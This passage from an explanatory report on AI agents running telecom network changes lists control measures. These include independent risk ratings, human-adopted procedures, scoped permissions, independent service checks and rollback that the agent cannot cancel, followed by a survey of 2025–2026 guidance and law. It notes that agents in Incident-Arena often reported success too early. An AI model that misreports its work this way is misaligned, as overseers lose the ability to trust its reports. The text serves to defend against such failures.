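1. For the risk rating, software should use live traffic as well as the inventory, and the agent should have no say in it. A run of successes should not lower the rating when the next change is different, as it did at Rogers.
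2. An agent can draft the method of procedure, but a named engineer should adopt it and answer for the result. The agent should then get permission only for the listed commands, on the listed machines, until the work is due to end.
3. The review needs at least one check that the agent did not write and that uses other evidence, such as a formal model of the network. A second copy of the agent reading the same document adds little.
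4. In the laboratory, engineers should run the agent many times, because it may act differently on each attempt. A safer method is to test a fixed script that the agent has written and let ordinary software run that script on the live network. The script cannot adapt to surprises, but it can stop.
5. An agent can work at any hour, but the people who may have to take over cannot. The maintenance window should therefore depend on when they are available, as well as on when traffic is low.
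6. A staged rollout needs one limit on the changes in progress across all agents together, not a separate limit for each agent.
7. Software that the agent cannot edit should check the service by making real calls. The agent's own report is not enough, since agents in Incident-Arena often reported success too early.
8. Rollback has to work without the agent or the distant data centre that runs its model. The automatic return to old settings that Rogers had left off would serve, as long as the agent cannot give the confirmation that cancels it.

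The limit in the sixth step conflicts with the pressure to patch. If a carrier allows one change at a time and watches the network for half an hour after each, it can make 48 changes a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. To install 5,000 patches in that time, it would have to bundle them in groups of three or four, watch for less time, or divide the network into parts that cannot affect one another. Dividing the network is the best solution but the hardest, because routers and signalling systems exist to connect those parts.

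Rollback is also less useful for faults that appear late. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July. After four months, a company that installs 200 patches a month has 800 possible causes to check, and one that installs 5,000 has 20,000. Engineers cannot undo four months of security patches to find the faulty one. They need a way to reduce the load while they search, and a record of every change, which an agent can keep more completely than most people.

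### Guidance and law in late 2026

Most official guidance on these questions is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines, so the advice applies more directly to a power station than to a telephone switch. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, test AI before relying on it, and maintain a safe way of running without it.

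CISA and partner agencies followed this with joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to give an agent no more access than it needs. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, as is the version for critical infrastructure that NIST has begun to develop.

American banks have even less guidance. In 2026 the federal banking agencies put AI agents outside the scope of their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. After the November outages, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the government to use defensive AI tools and regulate autonomous agents, as Cirrone (2026) reports in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*. Senator Mark Warner wants a law that makes companies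 disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are...*. Disclosure would help other companies learn from a failure, but it would also give everyone more flaws to patch.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telephone networks. The law requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and companies that use them to assign that task to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

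Even then, the duties may not cover many network agents. The Act's recitals describe safety components as those that directly protect the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, and they exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that only patches security flaws would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, although a bad patch could stop emergency calls. An agent that manages emergency-call gateways is more likely to be covered, but lawyers could argue about whether it protects people or only runs the service.

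Existing laws apply to carriers whether a person or an AI system makes the change. American carriers have to report large outages and put through 911 calls, and European ones have to manage security risks and report serious incidents under the NIS2 directive. In Australia, Nokia's staff locked the gateway at Regency Park, but the regulator took Optus to court. A carrier that let an AI agent do this work could also expect the regulator to hold it responsible.
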